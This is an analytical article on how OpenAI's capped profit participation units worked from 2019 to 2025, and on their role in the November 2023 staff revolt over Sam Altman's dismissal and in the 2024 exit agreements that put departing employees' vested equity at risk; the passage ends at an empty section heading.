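# OpenAI's profit participation units and the role of staff equity in governing an AI lab

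## What the units were and how they paid, 2019 to 2023

From 2019 until a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI granted its staff equity in the form of profit participation units (PPUs). A PPU was a claim on the company's future profits up to a cap, not a share of stock. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., kept control of the business that issued the units. The nonprofit board's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most work at least as well as people can, benefits all of humanity.

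A board that puts a mission ahead of profit may have to make decisions that cost unitholders money, and those unitholders are the staff who do the lab's work. This problem became public in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, while a sale of staff units was pending. It came up again in 2024 over the terms OpenAI set for departing employees. How much the units contributed to either episode depends on what they gave their holders.

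### A company under a charity

Donations paid for OpenAI's first years, and hiring strained the budget almost at once. In February 2016 Altman emailed Elon Musk, then the lab's largest backer, that it would need more money than planned, partly because of "the salaries in the field." TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* catalogs the exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which include the email. Computing soon became a large expense too. OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, on March 11, 2019, and said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, AI supercomputers and "attracting and retaining talented people."

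Charitable giving was nowhere near that scale. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists contributions of $33.6 million in 2019 and $2.7 million in 2020. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, explained in a talk excerpted in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that donors to a nonprofit never see any of their money again, so they are much harder to persuade.

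Being a charity also made it harder for OpenAI to recruit. Startups pay people partly in shares, which may end up worthless or worth a fortune, but a charity has no owners and so no shares to give. OpenAI LP let the lab offer what it described in the announcement as "startup-like equity." The new company was a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business and limited partners share in the returns. Investors and employees were the limited partners, and the nonprofit managed the partnership through a subsidiary, OpenAI GP LLC. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), a tax schedule covering 2021, lists that subsidiary as the partnership's controlling entity. About 100 people, most of the lab's staff, worked for OpenAI LP at its launch.

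In August 2018, Altman sent Musk a term sheet for the plan, with a purple box at the top advising investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." Jared Birchall, who handled Musk's business affairs, called the arrangement a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure," according to the exhibits in TechYes. He doubted that it fitted the story of a noble cause pursued for reasons other than money.

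### The order of claims and the size of the caps

Unlike an ordinary startup, OpenAI LP limited how much its backers could take out, a design OpenAI called "capped profit." Investors and staff had the first claim on returns, each up to a cap, and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, in which case most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

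OpenAI negotiated a separate cap on returns in advance with each limited partner. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times the sum invested, and the company expected to set lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell. Altman said in 2021 that the cap had come down to single digits, apparently referring to new investments.

Critics in 2019 doubted that a cap of 100 times the original investment was a meaningful limit. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. The objection later looked weaker. Sacra, a private research firm, estimated that the first investors had a paper return of 86 times their money by late 2023. The estimate is crude because it compares an $86 billion valuation with the $1 billion valuation at which they bought, without allowing for dilution by later investors. The cap also applied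 to money paid out, not to paper gains. Still, the estimate suggests that in under five years the first investors came close to a cap that had seemed out of reach.

The other early doubt was whether OpenAI would keep the caps at their original level. Irpan's *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, written the day after the announcement, was fairly relaxed about the new structure but repeated the critics' question, "How do we know the 100x figure won't change to 1000x later on?" The announcement didn't answer this, and OpenAI reserved the right to update the structure as the world changed. In 2023 The Economist and others reported that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged. Compounded, that rate would take a 100x cap past 200x in four years and past 600x in ten, so the cap would restrain only investors whose holdings grew even faster. The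 question no longer applies because the company now has conventional stock, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.

### What a capped unit was worth

For a member of staff, who received units as pay and put in no money, the natural starting point for a cap is the value of the grant. The payoff can then be written as

payoff = min(*V*, *c* × *G*)

where *V* is what the holding would be worth without a cap, *G* its value when OpenAI granted it, and *c* the cap multiple. The nonprofit receives whatever is left of *V*. This is a simplified model. It leaves out taxes, dilution and the years a holder might wait for profits to arrive.

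Suppose, purely as an assumption, that an employee receives a grant worth $1 million with a cap of 20x.

| Growth since the grant | Value without a cap | Employee receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | $5 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 20x | $20 million | $20 million | nothing |
| 100x | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |

The unit works like ordinary equity until its value has grown twentyfold. Every dollar of gain beyond that goes to the charity rather than the employee.

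Sutskever told the Stanford audience that equity in OpenAI was closer to a bond than to equity in a normal company, because "once it's paid out, it's gone." Unlike a normal company, OpenAI owed its investors and staff a finite amount. After paying it off, OpenAI would become a nonprofit again, possibly at about the time when AI was causing great economic disruption and a charity with large resources would be most useful.

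Capped units resembled bonds only in their limited upside. A bond issuer promises fixed payments on fixed dates, and bondholders can sue if they are not paid, whereas OpenAI promised unitholders no payment. Someone with capped units therefore bore a shareholder's risk of ending up with nothing, along with a cap on gains that shareholders do not have.

The same talk is the best public evidence that staff caps varied. "The earlier you join the company, the higher the cap is," Sutskever said, adding that the cap fell as the company succeeded. But he then explained this by the need to attract the first investors, and Stanford eCorner's transcript contains no figure for anyone's cap. So two people with grants of the same value could have had quite different caps, depending on when they joined.

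### The Aestas agreement

By 2023 staff held their units through two linked companies, Aestas, LLC and Aestas Management Company, LLC. A notice that OpenAI (2024) sent to a departing employee refers to units in the management company, which held matching units in Aestas, LLC. The public parts of the agreement governing Aestas, LLC (2023), dated April 10, 2023, are the closest thing available to the contract behind a staff grant.

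The first page warns, much as the 2018 term sheet did, that the company's duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit. The company "may never make a profit" and is under no obligation to do so, and it may put all of its cash flow into research without owing the members anything. Read literally, a unit entitled its holder to a share of distributions that the company never had to make. OpenAI GP, a subsidiary of the nonprofit, managed Aestas, LLC, and Altman signed the agreement as its chief executive. OpenAI GP also signed for the existing members as their attorney-in-fact, so the new terms did not need each employee's signature.

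Vesting, the schedule on which a grant becomes the employee's own, followed the usual Silicon Valley pattern. Nothing vested in the first year. A quarter vested on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly installments over the next three years. On a $1 million grant that means $250,000 after twelve months and then about $20,800 a month. Each new grant ran on its own clock, so a long-serving employee who kept receiving units always had some still to earn. Leaving ended the vesting and canceled whatever had not vested. (The agreement also let the company cancel the vested units of a leaver who did not sign a general release of legal claims, a power that came to light in 2024.)

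Even a fully vested unit was hard to turn into cash. A member could not transfer any part of an interest, directly or indirectly, without the company's prior consent, and a transfer made without it was void. The agreement prohibited trading on a securities exchange or the equivalent of a secondary market. It also prohibited any transfer that would leave Aestas, LLC with more than 2,000 holders of record or trigger reporting duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the company agreed to a private transfer, the seller had to pay the reasonable legal costs.

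### Tender offers as the way to cash

Because profits were uncertain and private sales could be vetoed, the one practical way left for staff to get cash was a tender offer, a sale organized by the company in which staff may sell equity to chosen investors or back to the company. Under a short clause in the Aestas agreement, vested units might be eligible for sale, through the corresponding units in the management company, in transactions that the manager organized or approved. The manager would decide how many units could be sold, when, at what price, by whom and to whom.

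OpenAI completed one such sale in early 2023. The Information reported that investors bought employees' profit units at a price that valued the company at roughly $27 billion, and that negotiations had begun the previous fall, alongside talks to raise billions of dollars from Microsoft. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time. The total sold did not become public.

Fortune (2024) reported that in a later sale, in December 2024, roughly 400 current and former employees could sell units to the Japanese investor SoftBank for $210 each, up to a total of $1.6 billion. They would receive an average of $4 million each if all of them sold and SoftBank bought the full amount. Fortune called the holdings restricted stock units, which is not the term in the contracts. Only people whose equity dated back more than two years could take part. Someone with a single two-year-old grant would have vested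 only half of it, so even after a generous sale, most newer employees had a reason to stay for the next one.

Tender offers let employees sell their units to outside investors at a price that followed OpenAI's valuation. The units were formally a claim on profits, to be paid when the nonprofit's subsidiary chose, but in practice employees got cash when investors wanted to buy into OpenAI. Employees hoping for cash therefore had good reason to care whether the next tender would go ahead and little need to think about profits in the 2030s.

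### Did the cap soften the profit motive?

The case for capping staff equity is that people whose gains are limited have less financial reason to support reckless bets, which is what a safety-minded board would want. The employee with a $1 million grant and a 20x cap reaches the cap when the holding is worth $20 million. If the company then considers a gamble with even odds of doubling or halving its value, a colleague with the same holding but no cap would have $25 million on average. The capped employee would have either $20 million or $10 million, an average of $15 million, and should oppose the gamble.

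The effect appears only near the cap. After fivefold growth, the same gamble would yield either $10 million or $2.5 million, an average of $6.25 million compared with the $5 million in hand, with or without the cap. Recent hires, and anyone with a high cap, had the same incentives as staff at an ordinary startup.

The cap also gives employees a reason to sell as their units approach it. An employee whose units are worth $18 million out of a possible $20 million has $2 million left to gain and $18 million to lose, and so should sell at the first chance. After the sale, that person has less reason to care what happens to the company, because it no longer affects their wealth. An uncapped shareholder can keep gaining, and so has more reason to stay invested in how the company does over the following decade.

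Both arguments start from the fact that the last stretch below the cap offers little reward, but they differ on what the employee wants in the meantime. Until the tender closes, nearly all of the $18 million is still at risk. An employee in this position would not want the company to gamble with its value, but would equally dislike a board decision that lowered the valuation for the sake of safety. The cap encouraged financial caution, but not caution about AI. It probably made people close to their limits less eager for enormous long-run profit, but it did little to make them indifferent to a board that might disrupt a sale.

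The argument for selling early also depends on what a buyer would pay, and no published document shows whether buyers inherited the seller's cap or received a new one. Under the Aestas agreement, the economic attributes of an interest passed to whoever acquired it, unless the agreement provided otherwise or the company consented to other terms. If a cap was one of those attributes, an investor who bought the $18 million holding could never collect more than $2 million above the purchase price, and would surely have offered less. If OpenAI instead gave buyers a new cap based on what they paid, a 20x multiple would let the investor collect up to $360 million before the nonprofit received anything from those units. Investors kept buying staff units as the valuation climbed from $27 billion to several times that, which suggests either that staff caps still left buyers ample room for profit or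 that buyers received new caps.

The size of the staff caps is also unknown. The public pages of the Aestas agreement contain no multiple, and a figure of ten times the original value has circulated online without a contract to support it. It is unclear whether the reported 20 percent annual increase would have applied to employees as well as investors. Without this information, nobody outside the company can say how many employees were near their caps in 2023, or what share of future profit the charity could realistically have expected.

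### Rules for directors with a stake

In 2019, OpenAI announced two rules to limit equity's influence on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay them. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the company's duty to its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake."

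The board had eight members when OpenAI published these rules, so at most three could hold stakes. Three directors were employees: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer. Sutskever said in 2023 that Altman had no equity but that the other founders did. The charity's tax return for 2020 seems to conflict with this. OpenAI answered no when asked on the return whether any listed director, officer or highly paid employee took part in an equity-based pay arrangement at the charity or a related organization, and both Brockman and Sutskever were listed. The return covers only one year, and the preparers may have classed capped units as something else. Either way, an outsider could not have used it to check who was entitled to vote.

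In the 2018 email to Musk, Altman planned to take no equity and liked "the idea of being completely unconflicted." Testifying in 2026, Altman confirmed holding an indirect interest in OpenAI through the startup investor Y Combinator, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. The published rules refer to stakes in the partnership but not to indirect ones. They also base conflicts of interest only on holdings, so a chief executive with no units could apparently vote on payouts to staff, even though anyone running a company has reasons beyond personal wealth to want it to grow and its employees to be content.

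Both rules applied only to directors. Employees had agreed in writing that pursuing the mission could mean losing their stake, but they could still resign. The 2019 safeguards did not cover what the board should do if many of them threatened to resign.

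## The dismissal of Sam Altman and the staff's stake, November 2023

The nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and neither staff nor investors had a vote. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and that usually only they and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert for Musk in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial that ended in a verdict for OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that he told the jury a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

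### Five days in November

When the board acted, staff were waiting for a tender offer to close. Investors led by Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's venture capital firm, planned to buy staff equity at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation in the sale earlier that year. Press reports put that earlier valuation at $27 billion, while *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* put it at $29 billion. The Information reported that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of equity, and possibly more. Press reports gave no price per unit. Divided evenly among the 770 people then at OpenAI, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, although other holders could also sell and long-serving staff had far more to sell than recent hires.

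On November 16, four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment: Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Quora founder Adam D'Angelo. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The next day the board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with it. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, lost his board seat and resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

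Within hours of Altman's dismissal, Thrive put the sale on hold and tied the staff payouts to his return, according to a New Yorker investigation excerpted on Readwise. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected the sale to fall through or the price to drop. That night the outlet added that the sale appeared safe after all, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

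On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision, and it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, responded by offering Altman and Brockman a new subsidiary to run and offering every OpenAI employee a job there. It verbally agreed to match what staff earned at OpenAI, according to a Business Insider report summarized by Best of AI, but some employees doubted that it would. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, made a rival offer to match OpenAI employees' full cash and equity.

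The staff letter appeared on Monday, November 20. Its signers called on the board to resign and reinstate Altman, and wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed by the end of the day. This is the best dated count; Field's later figure is "more than 750," with no total for the staff. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

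Altman returned late on Tuesday. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. The sale was expected to close in December but took until February 2024, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that it was complete at the valuation agreed before the crisis.

### An employee's position in three outcomes

Best of AI's summary puts a typical equity package at $2 million over four years, on top of a base salary starting at $300,000. An employee halfway through such a grant would have $1 million vested and $1 million still to vest, both valued at the tender price.

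| Outcome | Vested units | Unvested units | Cash in prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board prevails, sale fails | Kept, with no buyer at the old price | Keep vesting if the employee stays | Salary |
| Staff move to Microsoft | A claim on a company that has lost most of its staff | Canceled on leaving | Microsoft pay, plus any stock it chose to grant |
| Altman returns, sale proceeds | Salable, within the limits of the tender | Keep vesting | Salary, plus up to $1 million |

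The first outcome would not have wiped out the units. A later sale under a new chief executive was possible, presumably at a lower price. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that some investors considered writing their OpenAI holdings down to zero. This seems to have been a way of pressing the board, and an investor's write-down does not cancel anyone's units.

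Moving to Microsoft could have been worse for people with large vested holdings. A promise to match pay replaces future income but may not cover gains already made. SemiAnalysis, a research newsletter, guessed that Microsoft would give people who had been at OpenAI for several years more than $10 million each in Microsoft stock, vesting over several years, in exchange for their "now worthless PPUs". No published Microsoft offer contains such a term. Fortune (2023) concluded that employees had "a lot to lose" in this case too.

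Staff were threatening to leave, which would have cost many of them a lot of money, and the threat benefited them only if they never had to carry it out. Each person's best choice also depended on the others, because staying protected the units only if most colleagues stayed too. If most left, the units would be worth little, and it made sense to leave with them and negotiate with Microsoft as a group.

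### Why the board gave way

The board kept its authority throughout those five days. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three remaining directors could have outvoted him. But they couldn't make anyone work for the chief executive they appointed, and OpenAI was worth little without its researchers and the computers Microsoft supplied. *Amoral Drift* quotes Altman as saying earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

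Microsoft's offer also changed what a walkout would mean for the mission. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever's own answer at that point was "definitely" no. Toner's position makes sense if closing the lab would scatter its staff and slow down dangerous work. It is much harder to defend if the same people can do the same work under the same chief executive at Microsoft, where no charity would control them.

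Over the weekend, the directors sought another way to keep the lab running by discussing a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended very quickly. That left the board without a replacement team.

Most signers probably would not have gone to Microsoft. According to Wccftech's account of Business Insider's reporting, a former employee called the threat a bluff. But the directors could not test it without risking the whole lab, and the damage could have been severe if even a third of the researchers had left.

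### Why staff signed

Money is the obvious explanation, and the timing supports it. A sale worth millions of dollars to some employees was weeks from closing, and its lead investor had tied it to Altman's return. Sutskever, who probably had one of the largest holdings on the staff, gave testimony that points the other way. Asked in his deposition whether he had worried, on the Saturday after the dismissal, about losing his equity, he answered, "I was not concerned." But that Saturday was two days before he signed, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what the equity was worth. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he later disclosed at trial a stake worth about $7 billion, so he still had a financial interest in the company when he was deposed.

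OpenAI's growth is better evidence against the simplest financial explanation, that staff signed to rescue their December payout. The company had about 400 employees at the time of the early 2023 sale and 770 in November, so at least 370 people had joined in between. If the first-year wait in the Aestas agreement applied to them, they had no vested units to sell in December. At most 23 of them can have declined to sign, so nearly 350 signers would have had nothing to sell. They still had a financial reason to protect the company's value, because their unvested grants would be worth far more if OpenAI survived at $86 billion than if it collapsed.

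Loyalty to Altman moved some people. Several employees on work visas said they had signed even though quitting could cost them those visas. *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* (Carter, 2023) treats this as a sign of devotion, but it's a weaker sign if they expected the board to give in or Microsoft to hire them. The two best-known signers, Sutskever and Murati, wanted Altman back but were hardly devoted to him. Sutskever had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying," and Murati had supplied most of its screenshots. Murati testified that the problems with Altman continued after his return, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

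Other accounts also indicate that the board failed to explain itself. Altman testified that the directors gave him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). He had an interest in saying so, but people who had helped the board complained too. Murati testified that the process was not transparent and could not be trusted. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of an inside account, says that she and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and threatened that the executive team would otherwise quit. McCauley testified that directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman had been phoning employees to tell them of an "evil coup." Because the board had given no detailed account, staff had little to compare with that version of events.

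Toner answered that there was no single incident to announce. According to Fortune (2026), she testified that the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight. She also blamed Murati, who never told her own team how much her complaints had contributed. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." The texts shown at trial partly support her account. Early on Monday Murati wrote to Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive, and she still put her name first on the letter. A lack of information therefore cannot fully explain her decision to sign, though it may well explain the decisions of the hundreds of staff who had only a short blog post to go on.

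Sutskever and Murati both testified that they acted out of fear that the company would collapse. Sutskever called supporting Altman's return a "Hail Mary" and said that otherwise "the company would be destroyed," Observer reported. Murati said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart." Unlike loyalty to Altman, this fear explains how people who distrusted him could sign the letter. But much of the danger came from the threatened walkout itself, so each new signature made the fear more reasonable. The fear is also hard to separate from a financial motive, because a collapse would have destroyed the units along with the lab.

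Pressure from colleagues probably mattered most late on Monday. The reported count rose that day from just over 500 to 747, and by evening only about two dozen employees had not signed. According to Business Insider, many employees later said they had felt pressured to sign. Those accounts are anonymous and date from after Altman had won, when reluctant signers had reason to play down their part. This kind of pressure depends on a majority having already signed, so it can't explain the first few hundred signatures.

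Of the five explanations, fear of collapse fits the sworn testimony best, and the board's silence made that fear much easier to spread. How much financial interest contributed is unknown, because no published data match signers to their holdings. Trial disclosures cover only a few individuals, such as Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who confirmed in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Even a complete list of holdings would do little to explain who signed, because nearly everyone did. Comparing the order in which people signed with what each had vested would reveal more.

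### Staff power or a badly run dismissal?

*Amoral Drift* takes its title from a term coined by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for how market pressure leads companies to drop their social commitments. In their model, shareholders who prefer a responsible company still sell to a ruthless bidder, because no single shareholder's decision settles the outcome and so none feels responsible for it. Something similar may have happened with the letter, since an employee who cared about board oversight could sign as one of 747 without feeling that their signature had decided anything.

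The chapter identifies "superstakeholders," rather than shareholders, as the threat to the board. These are employees and suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. OpenAI had protected its board against investors' votes and lawsuits, but it paid its researchers in equity and depended on Microsoft for money and computing. The chapter suggests that when the board acted against those interests, it could only give in or risk the whole enterprise. The chapter concedes that this account is speculation. It also describes the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $29 billion to $80 billion as nearly 300 percent, when it was about 176 percent.

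More seriously, the argument conflates staff's power to force the board to act with their wish to do so. Staff had that power because their skills were scarce, so researchers paid entirely in cash could have threatened to leave for Microsoft just as effectively. Equity gave them a shared reason to want the valuation protected, and the pending sale gave them a deadline.

The competing explanation is that the directors lost through their own mistakes. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. His memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him, and he did not check it with several of the people it named. The directors made Murati interim chief executive without securing her public support, and the dismissal surprised investors. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way." On this view, a board with a prepared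 explanation and a committed successor could have dismissed Altman and kept most of the staff, whether or not they held units.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both at Harvard, blame the design of such boards. In the abstract of a 2026 paper posted on LexBlog, they criticize OpenAI and Anthropic for letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of investors' profit to give up. The only earlier case they know of is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, where they argue the guardians harmed investors and set back their own mission. Fried and Reiter worry about giving such directors power over other people's money at all, whereas the concern in *Amoral Drift* is that the board was too weak to resist people with equity.

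The board's well-documented mistakes may be enough to explain why the revolt was nearly unanimous, but they explain the investors' reaction less well. Thrive suspended the purchase within hours, before anyone could have judged how well the board had made its case, and it had good commercial reasons to want Altman back whatever the directors said. A better-prepared board might have kept the support of Murati and much of the staff, but it would still have had to persuade Thrive to go on buying at an $86 billion valuation or ask employees to accept less.

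## Exit agreements and threats to vested equity, 2024

In November 2023, equity gave OpenAI's employees a shared reason to resist the nonprofit board. It also gave the company power over employees who left. Until May 2024, OpenAI told them that they had to sign a release to keep units they had already earned. The contract it sent them also barred them for life from criticizing the company. Former employees know how a lab works and no longer depend on it for a salary, so they are useful to a board that wants to check what executives say.

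### A release of legal claims

OpenAI drew this power from the agreement governing Aestas, LLC, one of the two companies through which staff held their units. Section 7.5(c) gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a general release, a contract giving up legal claims against the company and its other members. If the employee missed the deadline, all their units, including vested ones, fell to zero as of the day they withdrew. They also had to pay back any distributions received since that day.

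The clause covered legal claims about events up to the departure and did not mention criticism or secrecy. It preserved some rights, such as the right to sue over anything the company did afterwards. But OpenAI wrote the release, which had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company."

Leaving the job did not automatically end someone's membership in Aestas, but the company could require a former employee to withdraw. OpenAI did so in its departure letter, which deemed the recipient a "Withdrawn Member" from the last day of employment. This started the 60-day period and made the former employee an "assignee," who could still receive distributions but had no right to vote or see the company's books. The company could buy an assignee's units at any time at "Fair Market Value."

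Section 7.5(d) let the company cancel vested units even if a departing member had signed everything. The grounds included removal for cause and removal because the company judged in good faith that keeping the member would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Dismissal alone was not one of the grounds, although Vox described the power as covering any employee whom OpenAI dismissed. Executives could still have argued that keeping a prominent critic would be materially adverse to the company.

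### What the exit contract added

The release that OpenAI sent to departing employees in 2024 required much more than a waiver of legal claims. The signer promised indefinitely not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The signer also had to keep the contract's terms confidential "now and forever," except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and was liable if any of them disclosed the terms. In return, OpenAI offered only the units that had already vested and no severance pay.

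If OpenAI established that a former employee had breached the exit agreement, it could recover their profit participation units and its legal fees. Departing employees who refused to sign risked having their units cancelled, while those who signed risked losing them later if they criticized the company. The agreement's secrecy clause also made it hard for current employees to find out what they would face when they left.

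The contract still allowed departing employees to give information to government agencies and to exercise labor rights that no contract can waive, so it mainly restricted public criticism. But those who helped an agency investigate gave up any money that might result from the investigation.

The contract was void unless the departing employee signed within seven days, although the Aestas agreement allowed 60. Missing the shorter deadline did not cancel anyone's units, but the employee then needed OpenAI to provide another acceptable release before the 60 days ran out. Vox reviewed two cases in which employees given seven days asked for more time. A company representative told one, who wanted another week, that the release "requires your signature within 7 days." The other, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity."

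### From cancellation to exclusion

One former employee refused the first contract and sought legal advice. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events." CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported the same wording in an exit agreement. The paperwork also required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI."

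Someone excluded in this way still owned their units, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing. But the owner could not sell the units privately or borrow against them without OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI never had to distribute profits. The units' remaining value depended on the chance that OpenAI would eventually distribute profits or allow a sale.

Suppose a leaver has units worth $2 million at the tender price, and that exclusion leaves an even chance of receiving that sum in ten years and otherwise nothing. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the units are worth

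$2 million × 0.5 ÷ 1.1¹⁰ ≈ $386,000

or about a fifth of the tender price. If the chance is one in ten, they are worth about $77,000. These odds are invented, but a leaver with rent to pay would have found it hard to justify much better ones.

OpenAI already treated former staff less favorably in its equity sales. CNBC found that they usually sold months after current staff, and that in at least two tender offers they could sell at most $2 million of equity, compared with $10 million for current employees. People who had joined competitors had to sell through separate private transactions. OpenAI said it had to share certain information with everyone in the same tender, which had included unannounced dealings with Microsoft. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a rival's employees out of the main sale, but it doesn't explain why former employees must promise silence before selling.

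Former staff also feared a forced buyout for $0, because they had told the tax authorities that each grant had a fair market value of $0 when they received it. A claim on future profits can plausibly be worth nothing when granted and a great deal several years later, so those tax filings probably would not have determined the buyout price. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

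### The disclosures of May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In an online discussion started by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth. He wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future." He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

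On May 17, Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism by former employees and its threat to their vested equity. Piper also reported that a departing employee who even acknowledged that the exit agreement existed would be violating it.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents contained a provision about canceling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

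Piper's second report for Vox, on May 22, included the documents, with executives' signatures. Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Six months earlier, almost the entire staff had called for Altman's return. CNBC reported that a departing employee wrote on the company's internal chat that "my trust in them has been completely broken."

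On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units," whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual." Kokotajlo confirmed in May that he had kept his units, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

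In a mutual agreement, OpenAI also promises not to disparage the departing employee. Senior staff probably had the best chance of negotiating one, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former staff silent. OpenAI did not publish how many people the exception covered.

### What the signatures prove

Four executives' names appear on the papers that Vox published.

| Document | Executives | What the leaver had to do to keep vested units |
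|---|---|---|
| Aestas, LLC agreement, April 2023 | Altman, chief executive | Sign a release of claims within 60 days |
| Departure letter, 2024 | Kwon, then general counsel, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Sign a release of claims within 60 days |
| General Release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Stay silent about OpenAI and about the contract's terms |

Altman's signatures prove that he formally approved the power to cancel vested units a year before he apologized for it. His apology was incomplete, because that power came from the agreement he had signed and not just from the exit papers. The signatures don't prove that he had read section 7.5(c), which begins on page 51 of a dense contract. That section doesn't ban criticism, so even if he knew about the release, he may not have known that OpenAI had added such a ban to it.

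Kwon's position is harder to defend. The departure letter is short, contains the threat in one plain sentence and carries his name as the company's top lawyer. Even if he signed such letters in bulk, the letter is difficult to reconcile with his account that the team had only recently caught the problem. Lightcap's document contains both the ban on criticism and the offer of vested units as the only payment, so anyone who read it would have understood the bargain.

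The contract looks adapted from a template. Two paragraphs are deliberately blank, and another refers to non-competition obligations that the contract never sets out, so carelessness could plausibly explain some of the wording. It does not explain the emails of spring 2024, in which company representatives used the threat to hurry people who wanted legal advice. Whatever Altman knew, at least some people at OpenAI understood what the contract could do.

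Altman and Kwon both signed for OpenAI GP, a subsidiary that the charity controlled. OpenAI GP had the power to punish departing staff, and the executives the board was meant to supervise used that power. The published documents do not show whether the directors knew.

### Would the contract have held up?

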